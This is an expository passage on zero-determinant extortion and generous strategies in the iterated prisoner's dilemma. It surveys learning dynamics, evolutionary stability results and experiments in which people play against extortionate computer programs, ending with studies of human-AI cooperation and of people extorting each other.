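
Even after a good first step, Y might get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change lowers its score, and X would then earn much less than it was aiming for.

Press and Dyson looked for such peaks by simulation. X played a fixed strategy with χ = 5, and Y took small steps that raised its own score. The gradient doesn't fully determine the direction of those steps, because Y may find some of its four probabilities easier to change than others, so they ran ten simulations with different weightings. All ten ended at about 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y, the scores they would get if Y always cooperated. Many more runs ended the same way. Press and Dyson thought a suitable path probably always exists, at least for the usual payoffs, but had no proof.

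Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, proved something stronger, namely that every path leads to the maximum scores. Their theorem has three conditions:

- X keeps its strategy fixed.
- T + S lies between 2P and 2R.
- Y changes its strategy smoothly and always in a direction that raises its score, without stopping where it could still improve or slowing to a standstill.

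The proof takes the derivative of Y's score with respect to each of its four probabilities. Apart from a positive factor, each derivative is a product of expressions that are linear in each of the other three probabilities. Such an expression reaches its largest and smallest values when each of those probabilities is 0 or 1, so it is enough to check eight combinations. Chen and Zinger found that no derivative is ever negative, so cooperating more never lowers Y's score. Until Y has in effect reached full cooperation, it always has some way to improve its score.

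Y ends up fully cooperative in effect, but its final strategy need not be (1, 1, 1, 1). Against an extortioner, Y ends up cooperating after any round in which it cooperated, whether X cooperated or defected. Its responses to its own defections can be anything, because it no longer defects. The theorem also covers tit-for-tat and the generous strategies, which lead the same learner to full cooperation, with each player scoring 3 points.

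Discounting doesn't necessarily change the outcome. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) extends Chen and Zinger's proof to games with discounted payoffs, under certain conditions on the payoffs and the discount factor w, and leaves the general case open. At constant defection, discounting doesn't change what Y gains from a cooperative move. The extortioner's reward for that move comes one round late, which multiplies its value by w. But an extortioner in a discounted game also divides its probabilities of cooperating by w, which makes the reward 1/w times as likely. The two effects cancel, and with χ = 3 the move again gains Y 15/13, provided that w is at least 9/13.

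These theorems apply to a learner that knows its gradient exactly. A learner that estimates its gradient from play has to observe enough rounds for X's responses to affect its score. In any single round Y earns more by defecting, so a learner that judged its moves one round at a time would never start to cooperate. An extortioner with a very small φ makes it harder for Y to learn to cooperate. Its strategy is close to (1, 1, 0, 0), in which X repeats its own last move forever, and Chen and Zinger show that a learner facing that strategy does best by defecting. I therefore expect a patient extortioner to choose a fairly large φ when its victim learns from short samples.

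### A learner that thinks about the extortioner

Press and Dyson call the naive learner an "evolutionary" player. They contrast it with a Y that has a theory of mind, meaning that Y believes X has a strategy and can change it in response to what Y does. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word "evolutionary" because evolution happens to populations and a single player only adapts. Their objection appears in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an exchange about Press and Dyson's paper on the website Edge. Chen and Zinger write "adapting player" instead.

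Even an evolutionary player that searches the whole space of strategies and finds the best one will give in, because full cooperation is the best strategy as long as X's strategy stays fixed.

For a Y with a theory of mind, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Here X proposes a split by choosing χ, and Y can refuse by defecting until both earn only P. At χ = 3, Y loses 0.91 points a round by refusing, and X loses 2.73.

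Y accepts this loss to try to make X lower χ. If X eventually moves to an even split of 3 points each, Y earns 1.09 more per round than it did under extortion, and recovers the loss from 100 rounds of refusal in about 83 rounds. X gives up only 0.73 per round by conceding, much less than it loses while Y refuses. Each player should therefore give in if it is convinced that the other will hold out.

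A theory of mind does not protect Y by itself. If X has fixed its strategy and stopped watching, Y's best response is the same whether or not it understands the situation. Press and Dyson advise X to leave its strategy in place against an evolutionary player, but to stay and watch for signs of refusal against a player with a theory of mind. Watching has a drawback for X, because a Y that notices it has reason to think refusal might work.

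If both players know about zero-determinant strategies, they can also agree to set each other's scores at R. In the Edge exchange, Press calls this an enforceable treaty. A player who breaks it can't raise its own score, because the other player controls it. The other player may also lower that score by the same amount and for the same length of time as the breach. Unlike tit-for-tat, the treaty leaves time to negotiate before anyone retaliates.

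### Who commits, and who adapts

The extortioner has an incentive to abandon the strategy it has committed to. Once Y always cooperates, X earns 3.73 a round at χ = 3, but it would earn 5 by always defecting. X also benefits from changing gradually, because it gains 2 points for every round that it switches from cooperation to defection against a full cooperator. If X were itself a naive learner, it would follow this incentive and undo the cooperation it had produced. Once X cooperated in less than a third of the rounds, Y would do better by always defecting, and when Y learned to do so, both would be back at P.

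A player can gain a lot by committing to a strategy first and letting the other player adapt, but only if it commits to the right one.

| Fixed strategy | Best response | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X extorts with χ = 3 | Y always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Y is generous with χ = 3 | X always cooperates | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Y always cooperates | X always defects | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Y always defects | X always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |

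If Y is the one to commit and picks the generous strategy, it earns 1.09 points a round more than it does under extortion, and X earns 0.73 less. Unconditional cooperation would be the worst strategy for Y to commit to, although it is the best response to extortion.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) show in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* why a player gains by conceding, even when both players enforce linear relations. They describe each player by its anchor and the slope of its relation, 1/χ, and each player's score is a weighted average of the two anchors. With χ = 3 on both sides, two extortioners score 1 each. If one becomes generous, it scores 1.5 and the remaining extortioner scores 2.5. If the other follows, both score 3. Each player raises its own score by raising its anchor, whatever the other does, but the first to do so scores less than the other until the other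 follows.

Their model, in which members of a population compete for offspring or imitators, also shows what happens when being ahead matters more than scoring well. In a population of two, extortion spreads because an extortioner outscores its sole rival. A learner that cared about the difference between its score and X's would also refuse to give in. At χ = 3, full cooperation puts it 1.82 points a round behind X, while constant defection leaves their scores equal.

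### The advantage of being slow

X may not need to commit fully if it changes more slowly than Y. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) simulates hosts that each play the repeated game with their own group of symbionts, the organisms living inside them. Members of both species reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. When the two species evolved at similar speeds, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first by adjusting to their particular hosts. But in the long run the hosts evolved extortionate strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus on average, which corresponds to an extortion factor above 9.

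The slower-evolving side wins here because its strategies last long enough for the other side to adapt to them, so selection favors those that still do well after that adaptation. A host that always defects does well only until its symbionts stop cooperating, whereas an extortionate host continues to do well after they adapt. Biologists call this advantage of slow evolution the Red King effect.

The effect depends on there being a benefit to share. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* cites work predicting that the faster species always has the advantage in purely antagonistic relationships. The effect also depends on the number of players. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) found in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* that faster evolution can be favourable in interactions among several individuals even where slower evolution is favourable between two.

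Learning speed alone also doesn't decide which side adapts to the other. Chen and Fu let both players learn at once and varied their relative speeds, from a fixed Y to a fixed X. Some of their Y players resist extortion by always cooperating after mutual cooperation and never cooperating after defecting on a cooperator. These players kept those two rules fixed and adjusted only their other two cooperation probabilities. They could bring X to a fair split even when they learned quickly.

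## Does extortion survive in an evolving population?

Extortion usually dies out in a large population. Strategies that score well spread, so a successful extortioner soon meets copies of itself. Extortioners never cooperate after mutual defection, so two of them eventually get stuck defecting and earn P each. Extortion does better in very small populations, and when its victims belong to a separate population that evolves faster.

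### Who invades whom

In evolutionary game theory, the members of a population play each other, and strategies with higher average scores spread through reproduction or imitation. A new strategy invades if its first few players earn more than the residents. The table shows the row player's average score against the column player, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The extortioner plays the χ = 3 strategy (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, and nobody makes mistakes.

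| | Extortioner | Tit-for-tat | Full cooperator | Full defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 1 | 3.73 | 1 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Full cooperator** | 1.91 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Full defector** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

- Extortioners earn 1 from each other. A full cooperator earns 1.91 from them and invades. A lone tit-for-tat player earns 1, like the residents, but a few of them earn 3 whenever they meet each other, so they spread too.
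- Full cooperators earn 3 from each other. Extortioners invade with 3.73 and full defectors with 5.
- Tit-for-tat players also earn 3 from each other, and they hold extortioners and defectors to 1, so neither can invade.
- Full defectors earn 1 from each other. A full cooperator earns 0 and fails. An extortioner earns 1, exactly what the residents earn, so its numbers rise or fall by chance. Biologists call this neutral drift.

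Extortioners and full cooperators can each invade the other, so the two can coexist. They balance at four extortioners to five cooperators, when both average 2.52. A full defector would average 3.22 in this mixture and so invades it. Tit-for-tat would average 2.11 and cannot invade, because it earns the same as a full cooperator against cooperators and less against extortioners. *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) states that tit-for-tat can also invade such a mixture, but this contradicts the paper's own payoff matrix.

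### Winning every match and dying out

Win-stay, lose-shift loses to the χ = 3 extortioner, 1.45 to 2.36. It still replaces extortioners in a large population because it earns more than they do against both kinds of opponent. Against an extortioner, it earns 1.45, while another extortioner would earn 1. Against a win-stay, lose-shift player, it earns 3, while an extortioner would earn 2.36.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) shows the same pattern with an equalizer, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which fixes every opponent's score at 2. Two equalizers therefore earn only 2 each when they play each other. The equalizer beats win-stay, lose-shift by 2.45 to 2, but win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each against one another. In the paper's equations for an infinite population, win-stay, lose-shift drove out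 the equalizer from every starting mixture tried.

Their simulations gave the same result with 1,024 agents. At each step, every agent played one move against each of eight others, and the program replaced 0.1% of the population. Agents reproduced in proportion to their average payoff, so the model has no separate setting for the strength of selection. A pair played about 500 moves before the program replaced one of them.

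The equalizer did worse with mutation. Without mutation, it narrowly beats a forgiving strategy that Adami and Hintze call the "general cooperator", earning 2.125 from it while general cooperators earn 2.11 from each other. When each of a strategy's probabilities had a 1% chance of mutating at reproduction, populations that started with the equalizer evolved into general cooperators within about 500 generations. Most mutants of a ZD strategy are not ZD strategies, so the equalizer also had to compete with its own mutated descendants.

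An equalizer gives its opponents the same payoff it gives another equalizer, but an extortioner gives any opponent that earns a surplus more than it gives another extortioner. Adami and Hintze conclude that extortion is not evolutionarily stable at any finite χ.

### Recognising one's own kind

An extortioner could avoid this problem by cooperating with other extortioners and extorting everyone else. Adami and Hintze gave their equalizer a tag that let it recognise its copies. Tagged players earned a payoff of 3 from each other, and they displaced full defectors once they made up more than 20% of the population.

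The advantage shrinks if the opponents can read tags too. Opponents that cooperate with each other and defect against the tagged equalizers win unless the equalizers start as more than 69% of the population. For the χ = 3 extortioner, the threshold is zero when only the extortioners can read tags and 50% when their opponents can too. The extortioner does better than the equalizer because a defector never outscores it.

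Other players can also fake the tag. An extortioner with a longer memory could recognize its own kind by their moves, but mimics could imitate those moves too. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives no advantage in the scores of a single match. In a population, a strategy's success also depends on how it plays against its own copies, and a longer memory can help with that.

### A stepping stone to cooperation

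Although extortion rarely lasts, it can help a population escape from mutual defection. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund studied this in the donation game, in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 3. The payoffs T, R, P and S are then 3, 2, 0 and −1. In each step of their simulation, one player compares its average score with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

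1 / (1 + exp[−s × (the other's lead)])

where s is the strength of selection. They set s to 1, so a player copies someone who is 1 point ahead with probability 0.73.

A population with only full defectors and win-stay, lose-shift players spent most of its time in defection, whatever its size. A lone win-stay, lose-shift player averages −0.5 against defectors, who earn 0 from each other. Adding extortioners with χ = 2 changed the outcome in sufficiently large populations:

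1. Extortioners earn 0 among defectors, like everyone else, and can become common by neutral drift.
2. Win-stay, lose-shift earns 0.42 from an extortioner. Once extortioners exceed about 54% of a large population, a newcomer playing win-stay, lose-shift does better than the residents.
3. As win-stay, lose-shift spreads, its players earn 2 from each other, while extortioners earn only 0.84 from them and disappear.

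Extortioners were never the most common strategy. Tit-for-tat worked slightly better as a stepping stone, because selection favours it among defectors once a few tit-for-tat players are present, whereas extortioners spread among defectors only by chance.

Hilbe and colleagues then allowed every memory-one strategy. They introduced 10 million random mutants one at a time, and each either took over the population or vanished before the next arrived. Selection was much stronger here (s = 100), so even a lead of 0.05 points made copying 99% likely. They tested populations of 2 to 100 players and found that only small ones spent more time close to extortion than expected by chance. In the preprint, they put the limit at about 10 players for these settings. Larger populations moved towards win-stay, lose-shift and earned more on average.

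Whether extortioners can hold off a newcomer depends on population size. Suppose a lone newcomer in a population of M earns the same surplus from each of the M − 1 extortioners. Each extortioner earns χ times that surplus from the newcomer and no surplus from the other extortioners. The newcomer therefore earns more on average only if M − 1 is greater than χ. With χ = 3, extortioners can hold off a lone newcomer in a population of up to four.

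### Hosts and symbionts

Extortioners don't have this problem if their victims form a separate population, because extortioners then never play each other. They could still gain by switching to full defection once the victims cooperate, but slow evolution kept the hosts in the previous section's simulation from doing so.

That simulation had 80 hosts with 25 symbionts each, the same donation payoffs and a selection strength of 10. All of them started as full cooperators, and mutations changed the four probabilities by small random amounts. Hilbe and colleagues show two typical runs of 1,000 host generations.

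In the run where hosts and symbionts evolved at the same rate, both species ended up defecting. In the other run, symbionts evolved 500 times faster than hosts. By the end, the hosts averaged more than 2 points, the payoff for mutual cooperation, while the symbionts averaged close to 0.

Rewards for cooperation also affect which side does better. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* models interactions among several players from two species, one evolving eight times as fast as the other. The faster species received the larger share unless the rewards were large enough, in which case the slower species did.

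### Good strategies

In a single large population, a strategy needs to earn R from its own copies while denying that score to anyone who exploits it. The "good" strategies that Akin defined do both. A memory-one strategy (1, p₂, p₃, p₄) is good when

- p₃ × (T − R)/(R − S) is less than 1 − p₂, and
- p₄ × (T − R)/(R − P) is less than 1 − p₂.

The first condition stops a player that defects only after mutual cooperation from reaching R. The second stops a player that always defects from doing so. If a strategy withstands both of these opponents, no other opponent can exploit it in this way, however long that opponent's memory.

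With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the conditions become 2p₃/3 < 1 − p₂ and p₄ < 1 − p₂. Tit-for-tat and the generous ZD strategies satisfy both. Full cooperation fails because p₂ is 1. Win-stay, lose-shift narrowly fails the second condition, since a full defector averages exactly R against it. Win-stay, lose-shift is good in the donation game above, where a full defector averages 1.5 against it and R is 2. Its success in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues therefore depends partly on the payoffs used.

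Akin proved that a good strategy that opens with cooperation resists invasion in a large population if none of its rivals always cooperates after mutual cooperation. A rival that does can coexist with it, because it also earns R. A population of extortioners, by contrast, can be invaded by any strategy that sometimes cooperates after mutual defection, if players open with defection and T + S exceeds 2P.

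Whether extortion survives depends on what makes a strategy spread. Akin considered populations of ZD strategies, excluding tit-for-tat, whose enforced relations make both players' scores rise together. When a strategy's growth depends on its own score, the strategy with the highest anchor takes over, which favours generosity. When growth depends on a player's lead over its opponent, the strategy with the lowest anchor takes over, which favours extortion.

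### Why generous strategies resist replacement

A generous player bears the larger part of any loss from failed cooperation, so it looks like an easy target. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that it can hold its own if it isn't too generous. They call a resident strategy robust if no mutant has a better chance of replacing it than a mutant that makes no difference to payoffs, whose chance is 1/N in a population of N. (Their χ is the inverse of the one used here.) Under weak selection, a generous ZD strategy is robust when

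χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1)

and χ is above 1. The limit is 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 in very large populations.

The limit of 2 arises because, under weak selection in a large population, a new strategy spreads only if mutants earn more than residents when they make up a third of the population. The most dangerous mutants cooperate fully with each other, so they earn R in those matches. They earn L less than R in the two thirds of their matches that are against residents. Residents earn χL less than R in the third of their matches that are against mutants. Residents therefore earn less than mutants on average only if χ is greater than 2.

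For example, suppose the mutants defect against residents and cooperate with each other, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Resident strategy | Residents' average | Mutants' average |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, χ = 1.5: (1, 1/13, 1, 2/13) | 2.29 | 2.05 |
| Generous, χ = 3: (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) | 2.23 | 2.49 |

Stewart and Plotkin also proved that robust generous strategies can replace any ZD strategy whose anchor is below R, provided the population has more than two members. They then simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, using the same donation payoffs and copying rule as Hilbe and colleagues, with a selection strength of 1. Each population began with an extortion strategy, and mutation could produce only ZD strategies. The average anchor rose from P towards R.

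In a further simulation, any memory-one strategy could arise, and the simulation ran until 10 million mutants had taken over the population in turn. Selection strength times population size was 100, so a population of 100 again had a strength of 1. All but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous ZD strategies as expected by chance. Those strategies occupy only a small part of the strategy space, so the populations weren't necessarily generous most of the time.

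This fits Hilbe and colleagues' finding that evolution disfavours ZD strategies as a group, since most of them are not generous. The two studies differ more over win-stay, lose-shift. Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that can replace it, and generous ZD strategies sometimes beat it when mutations were frequent, although selection also strongly favoured strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that most studies test ZD strategies against a particular collection of opponents. Extortion repeatedly fails in large populations in the models here, but which strategy replaces it depends on the payoffs, the mutation rate and the available rivals.

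All these models also keep payoffs fixed. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) reports that cooperation can break down when payoffs evolve along with strategies.

### Neighbours on a network

In the models discussed so far, any player could meet any other. When players interact only with their neighbours, the result depends on how they choose new strategies. Szolnoki and Perc (2014) found the already known outcomes when players imitated successful neighbours or when offspring replaced neighbours.

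In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014), the same researchers compared imitation with "myopic" updating, in which a player tends to switch to a strategy that would earn more against its current neighbours. Players could use extortion, tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, full cooperation or full defection. Under imitation, extortion and full cooperation disappeared for all the payoffs they tried. Under myopic updating, all five strategies could coexist if the temptation to defect was large enough, or if some players had many more neighbours than others.

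Defectors first formed clusters among the win-stay, lose-shift players, and extortioners and tit-for-tat players then spread among the defectors by neutral drift. Extortioners allow full cooperators to spread, because a full cooperator can earn more next to an extortioner than a defector can. A myopic player is close to a naive learner. An imitator instead copies whoever is ahead, so if its neighbors were an extortioner and its victim, it would copy the extortioner.

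### An extortioner outside the population

A single extortioner with a fixed strategy faces no selection and never meets copies of itself, so the low score that extortioners earn from each other doesn't affect it. The instability results therefore don't contradict Press and Dyson's conclusion about a fixed extortioner and a naive learner. The slowly evolving hosts come closest to this situation, and they did well.

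The extortioner's payoff still depends on how its opponents change. If they each try to raise their own score against the extortioner, they move towards full cooperation. If they copy the extortioner because it outscores them, its payoff falls to P, the payoff for mutual defection.

Evolution also affects which opponents the extortioner is likely to meet. The next table compares the extortioner's score with a full cooperator's against the same fixed opponents, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no mistakes.

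| Opponent | Extortioner with χ = 3 | Full cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperator | 3.73 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 3 |
| Generous, χ = 1.5 | 1.86 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 3 |

This extortioner would earn more by cooperating with strategies that do well in large populations than by extorting them. Extortion earns more only against full cooperators, including naive learners that have become full cooperators in response to it.

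## Do people give in to extortion?

People give in to extortion less than a naive learner would. In games of 60 rounds, students facing an extortionate computer program cooperated in about a third of the rounds, although they would have earned the most by cooperating in all of them. People gave in much more when they played 500 rounds and knew the opponent was a machine. People rarely extort each other in a game between equals, but many do when they have more power than their partner or can win a prize for finishing ahead.

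### Sixty students against four programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) recruited 60 students from a first-year biology course in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, for payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. The experimenters did not tell the students how long the game would last or that their opponent was a computer.

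Two programs were extortionate, one with χ = 3 and one with χ = 1.5, and two were generous, with the same two values. At χ = 3, the extortionate program played (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) and the generous one played (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11), the strategies worked out earlier. The table gives average scores per round in units of 10 cents, so the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The students' scores follow from the programs' scores and the enforced relation.

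| Program | Students | Program's score | Students' score | Program's score against a full cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, χ = 3 | 16 | 1.92 | 1.31 | 3.73 |
| Extortion, χ = 1.5 | 14 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 3.31 |
| Generous, χ = 1.5 | 14 | 2.35 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
| Generous, χ = 3 | 16 | 2.37 | 2.79 | 3.00 |

The students' earnings closely match these figures. Excluding a €10 attendance fee, students averaged €7.65 against the strong extortioner and €16.78 against the strongly generous program, which is 1.28 and 2.80 a round.

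The extortionate programs beat every student they faced, but the generous programs earned about 18% more. The strong extortioner collected only a third of the surplus it would have taken from a full cooperator.

Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones, and the gap widened as they played. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. Against the extortionate programs, it rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, which could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity. Fewer than 14% cooperated every time against extortion, while more than 63% did so against generosity.

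### What refusing costs

The students who faced the strong extortioner could have earned about €11.45 by always cooperating, so they gave up about €3.80 each. The program's total was about €11 lower than it would have been against a student who always cooperated.

Hilbe and colleagues therefore treat withheld cooperation as a form of costly punishment, in which someone pays to reduce another player's earnings. Among students facing the strong extortioner, those who cooperated in 10 percentage points fewer rounds earned 1.1 cents less per round, and the program earned 2.9 cents less. The program's loss was about 2.6 times the student's, close to the usual ratio in experiments where people can pay to fine each other.

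Setting χ = 3 produces a ratio of about 3 whatever the opponent's reasons for defecting, so the ratio is not evidence that the students meant to punish anyone. A student who had not worked out that cooperating would increase their own payoff would have done the same damage as one who was angry about the split.

In a conventional experiment between two people, researchers could hardly measure how much a player loses by withholding cooperation, because they would not know the other player's strategy. For example, a player loses nothing by withholding cooperation from someone who always defects.

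### Longer games and disclosed machines

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, varied the length of the game and what people knew about the opponent. At Zhejiang University in China, 256 students each played against one of the same two programs, with χ = 3. Half played about 60 rounds and half about 500. The researchers told half of each group that their opponent was a fixed computer program, and the rest only that it was fixed. The two programs, two lengths and two descriptions made eight groups of 32 students.

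| Rounds | Students knew it was a computer | Program with the higher score | Cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous | No clear trend |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 500 | No | Generous | Fell |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate | Rose |

In the 500-round games with disclosure, the extortioner averaged 2.94 a round and the generous program 2.26. The extortioner earned more than 3 a round, the payoff for mutual cooperation, from half of its opponents, and its overall average rose to 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. The students earned about 1.65 a round against the extortioner and about 2.75 against the generous program, as the enforced relations imply.

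These students cooperated about equally with both programs, in 68.4% of rounds against the extortionate one and 64.5% against the generous one. Against the extortionate program, their cooperation rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100. Press and Dyson predicted this gradual surrender, although it was still incomplete after 500 rounds.

The program's moves are partly random, so a few rounds reveal little about its strategy. The long game gave students time to learn it. But time alone did not help the extortioner, as students who did not know they faced a machine became less cooperative over 500 rounds.

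Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness and reciprocity from a machine. They also point out that people who answer each defection with another may never discover that cooperating would earn them more. Students who knew they were playing a computer were more willing to cooperate after it had defected, so they had more chances to learn this.

However, disclosure changed the students' reasons for resisting as well as their feelings about fairness. Someone who believes the opponent is a person might hold out for better terms, which is pointless against a fixed program. The students without disclosure had heard that the opponent was "fixed", but they could have taken this to mean they would keep the same partner throughout. So the experiment can't separate indifference to unfairness from a correct belief that resistance is useless. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people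 would respond the same way to a human they knew was using a fixed strategy.

In either case, telling the students that they were playing a machine did not protect them. Given enough time, those who knew became easier to extort.

### Slow learning or a concern for fairness?

Neither explanation alone accounts for the four results in the table above. If people only needed time to learn, the extortioner should have won both 500-round comparisons. If they only objected to unfair treatment by another person, disclosure alone should have let the extortioner win in 60 rounds.

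Hilbe and colleagues considered both explanations in 2014 and favoured the fairness explanation. They argued that the generous programs were as complex as the extortionate ones and gave similar financial incentives, yet students learned to cooperate with the generous ones within 60 rounds. At χ = 3, the incentive to cooperate is slightly stronger against the extortionate program, at 0.91 a round compared with 0.77 against the generous one.

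But the extortioner is harder to learn from than the generous program. After a student cooperates, the generous program always cooperates in the next round. The extortioner does so with probability 0.69 if it has just cooperated too, and 0.54 if it has just defected. A student who tries cooperating with the extortioner will therefore often see it defect in the next round, even though cooperating benefits the student on average. Slow learning could explain part of the difference between the programs.

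More than half of the students said in a questionnaire that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. That wish conflicts with earning the most only when the opponent is an extortioner, because full cooperation then produces the most unequal result. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* also concludes, from a re-analysis of the 2014 data, that fairness matters.

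Simple reciprocity might explain much of the gap, even if the students had no sense of being extorted. They cooperated with probability 0.811 if the program had cooperated in the previous round and 0.220 if it had defected. In a long game, a player who cooperated with these probabilities would do so in about 37% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones. The students' actual rates were 34% and 68%. The calculation treats 60 people as one average player, so it misses those who refused outright and those who gave in completely. But it shows that the students need not have recognised the extortion, which is hard to spot because no single move reveals it.

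de Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, found further support for reciprocity. They asked participants before each round how likely the opponent was to cooperate. Cooperation was about 31 percentage points lower against extortion than against generosity, and lower expectations accounted for about two thirds of that difference in their statistical analysis. The rest went with how much joy people reported feeling. An analysis of this kind can't prove what caused what, but it fits people who cooperate when they expect cooperation in return.

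People can also fail to find the best response when fairness is not an issue. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2024), participants played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer that they knew would punish any defection by defecting from then on. Only 1–2% always behaved as rational choice theory predicts, and only 3–5% did so at least 95% of the time. The computer's strategy is much easier to understand than extortion, because it involves no chance and the participants knew it in advance. It would be surprising if most people found the best response to an extortioner within 60 rounds.

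The experiments suggest that people start by reciprocating, do so less strictly with machines, and need many rounds to learn that cooperating earns them more. Some probably resist extortion for longer because they dislike unfair outcomes.

### Other samples and other machines

The 2014 result holds beyond German biology students. Wang and colleagues replicated it in China in both conditions without disclosure. De Melo and Terada found the same pattern among 321 adults in the United States, recruited online and mostly older than 21. Participants played 20 rounds against the same two programs, believing that their opponents were other people. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 2, each 2 higher than in the usual game.

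De Melo and Terada also gave the programs virtual faces. Some faces smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the participant, while others smiled after exploitation and showed regret after mutual cooperation. The friendlier pattern increased cooperation with the generous program but did not significantly affect cooperation with the extortioner. Participants also judged the extortioner's expressions less genuine.

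The online participants had little reason to care about their scores. Their points bought tickets in a single $30 lottery, worth about 9 cents per person on average, on top of a fixed payment of $2.50. Refusing an unequal split is easy when it costs almost nothing. The German students had more to lose, but even they gave up only a few euros.

There is much less evidence that people eventually give in. It comes mainly from the 32 Chinese students who knew they were playing an extortionate machine for 500 rounds. They clearly gave in, and the effect was statistically strong, but there is no comparable result from a second laboratory, an older group or a game with high stakes.

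Recent experiments with AI opponents bear on this only indirectly, because they did not use extortionate ZD strategies. They do confirm that people treat machines differently:

- Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play 50 rounds against each of three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. All three were in fact GPT-4 Turbo, according to the paper's summary of the set-up. The label alone changed most measures of how people cooperated.
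- Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared learning algorithms that imitated people with ones that maximised profit. A theoretical threshold for when cooperation should occur predicted people's behaviour better when they faced the profit-maximising kind.
- *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) tested selfish, cooperative and fair language-model agents with 1,152 people. People usually cooperate less with machines than with each other, but the study found that language-model agents could remove this gap in games where the players communicate.

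If people care less about how a machine behaves and how it fares, that could explain both why they cooperate less with machines and why disclosure helped the extortioner in the Chinese study, although the two results seem to conflict. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, note that people are more likely to exploit AI for personal gain. Someone who feels little guilt about exploiting a machine may also feel little resentment when it exploits them. The disclosed generous program in China earned only 2.26 a round, compared with the 3 it would have earned from full cooperation.

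This would probably change if the program's winnings went to somebody. Nobody received them in the Chinese experiment, so the students had no person to resent.

*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) adds that most such studies use pairs. In its own experiment with mixed groups of humans and AI, cooperation depended on how the members behaved, not on whether they were human.

### When people extort each other

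Extortion is uncommon between equals, perhaps because a person has to discover an extortionate strategy and then maintain it while the partner resists, whereas a program keeps to one automatically.

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paired 102 biology students in Kiel for 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In 15 pairs, the students played only for the usual payoffs. They cooperated in 55% of rounds, and the researchers found signs of generous strategies but not of extortion. In another 18 pairs, one student could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and in the last 18 pairs, either student could. Cooperation was 35% in both bonus conditions.

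The bonus was large compared with earnings from the game, since 49 rounds of mutual cooperation paid €14.70. When only one student in each pair could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible students finished at least 10% ahead, but only two of their partners did. Becks and Milinski identified 19 students across the two bonus conditions whose behaviour resembled extortion. These students finished ahead, and their partners did not earn less by cooperating more.

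Partners often responded by defecting, but this did not make the extortioners more cooperative. When only one player could win the bonus, extortioners returned their partners' cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. These extortioners earned much more than the generous players in the ordinary game, but would have earned less without the bonus.

This agrees with the evolutionary models in which extortion spreads when success depends on being ahead, since the bonus directly rewarded a lead. However, the behaviour was not strictly extortion. The researchers identified extortioners partly by whether they had finished ahead, and some of these players scored less than their partners when cooperation was low.

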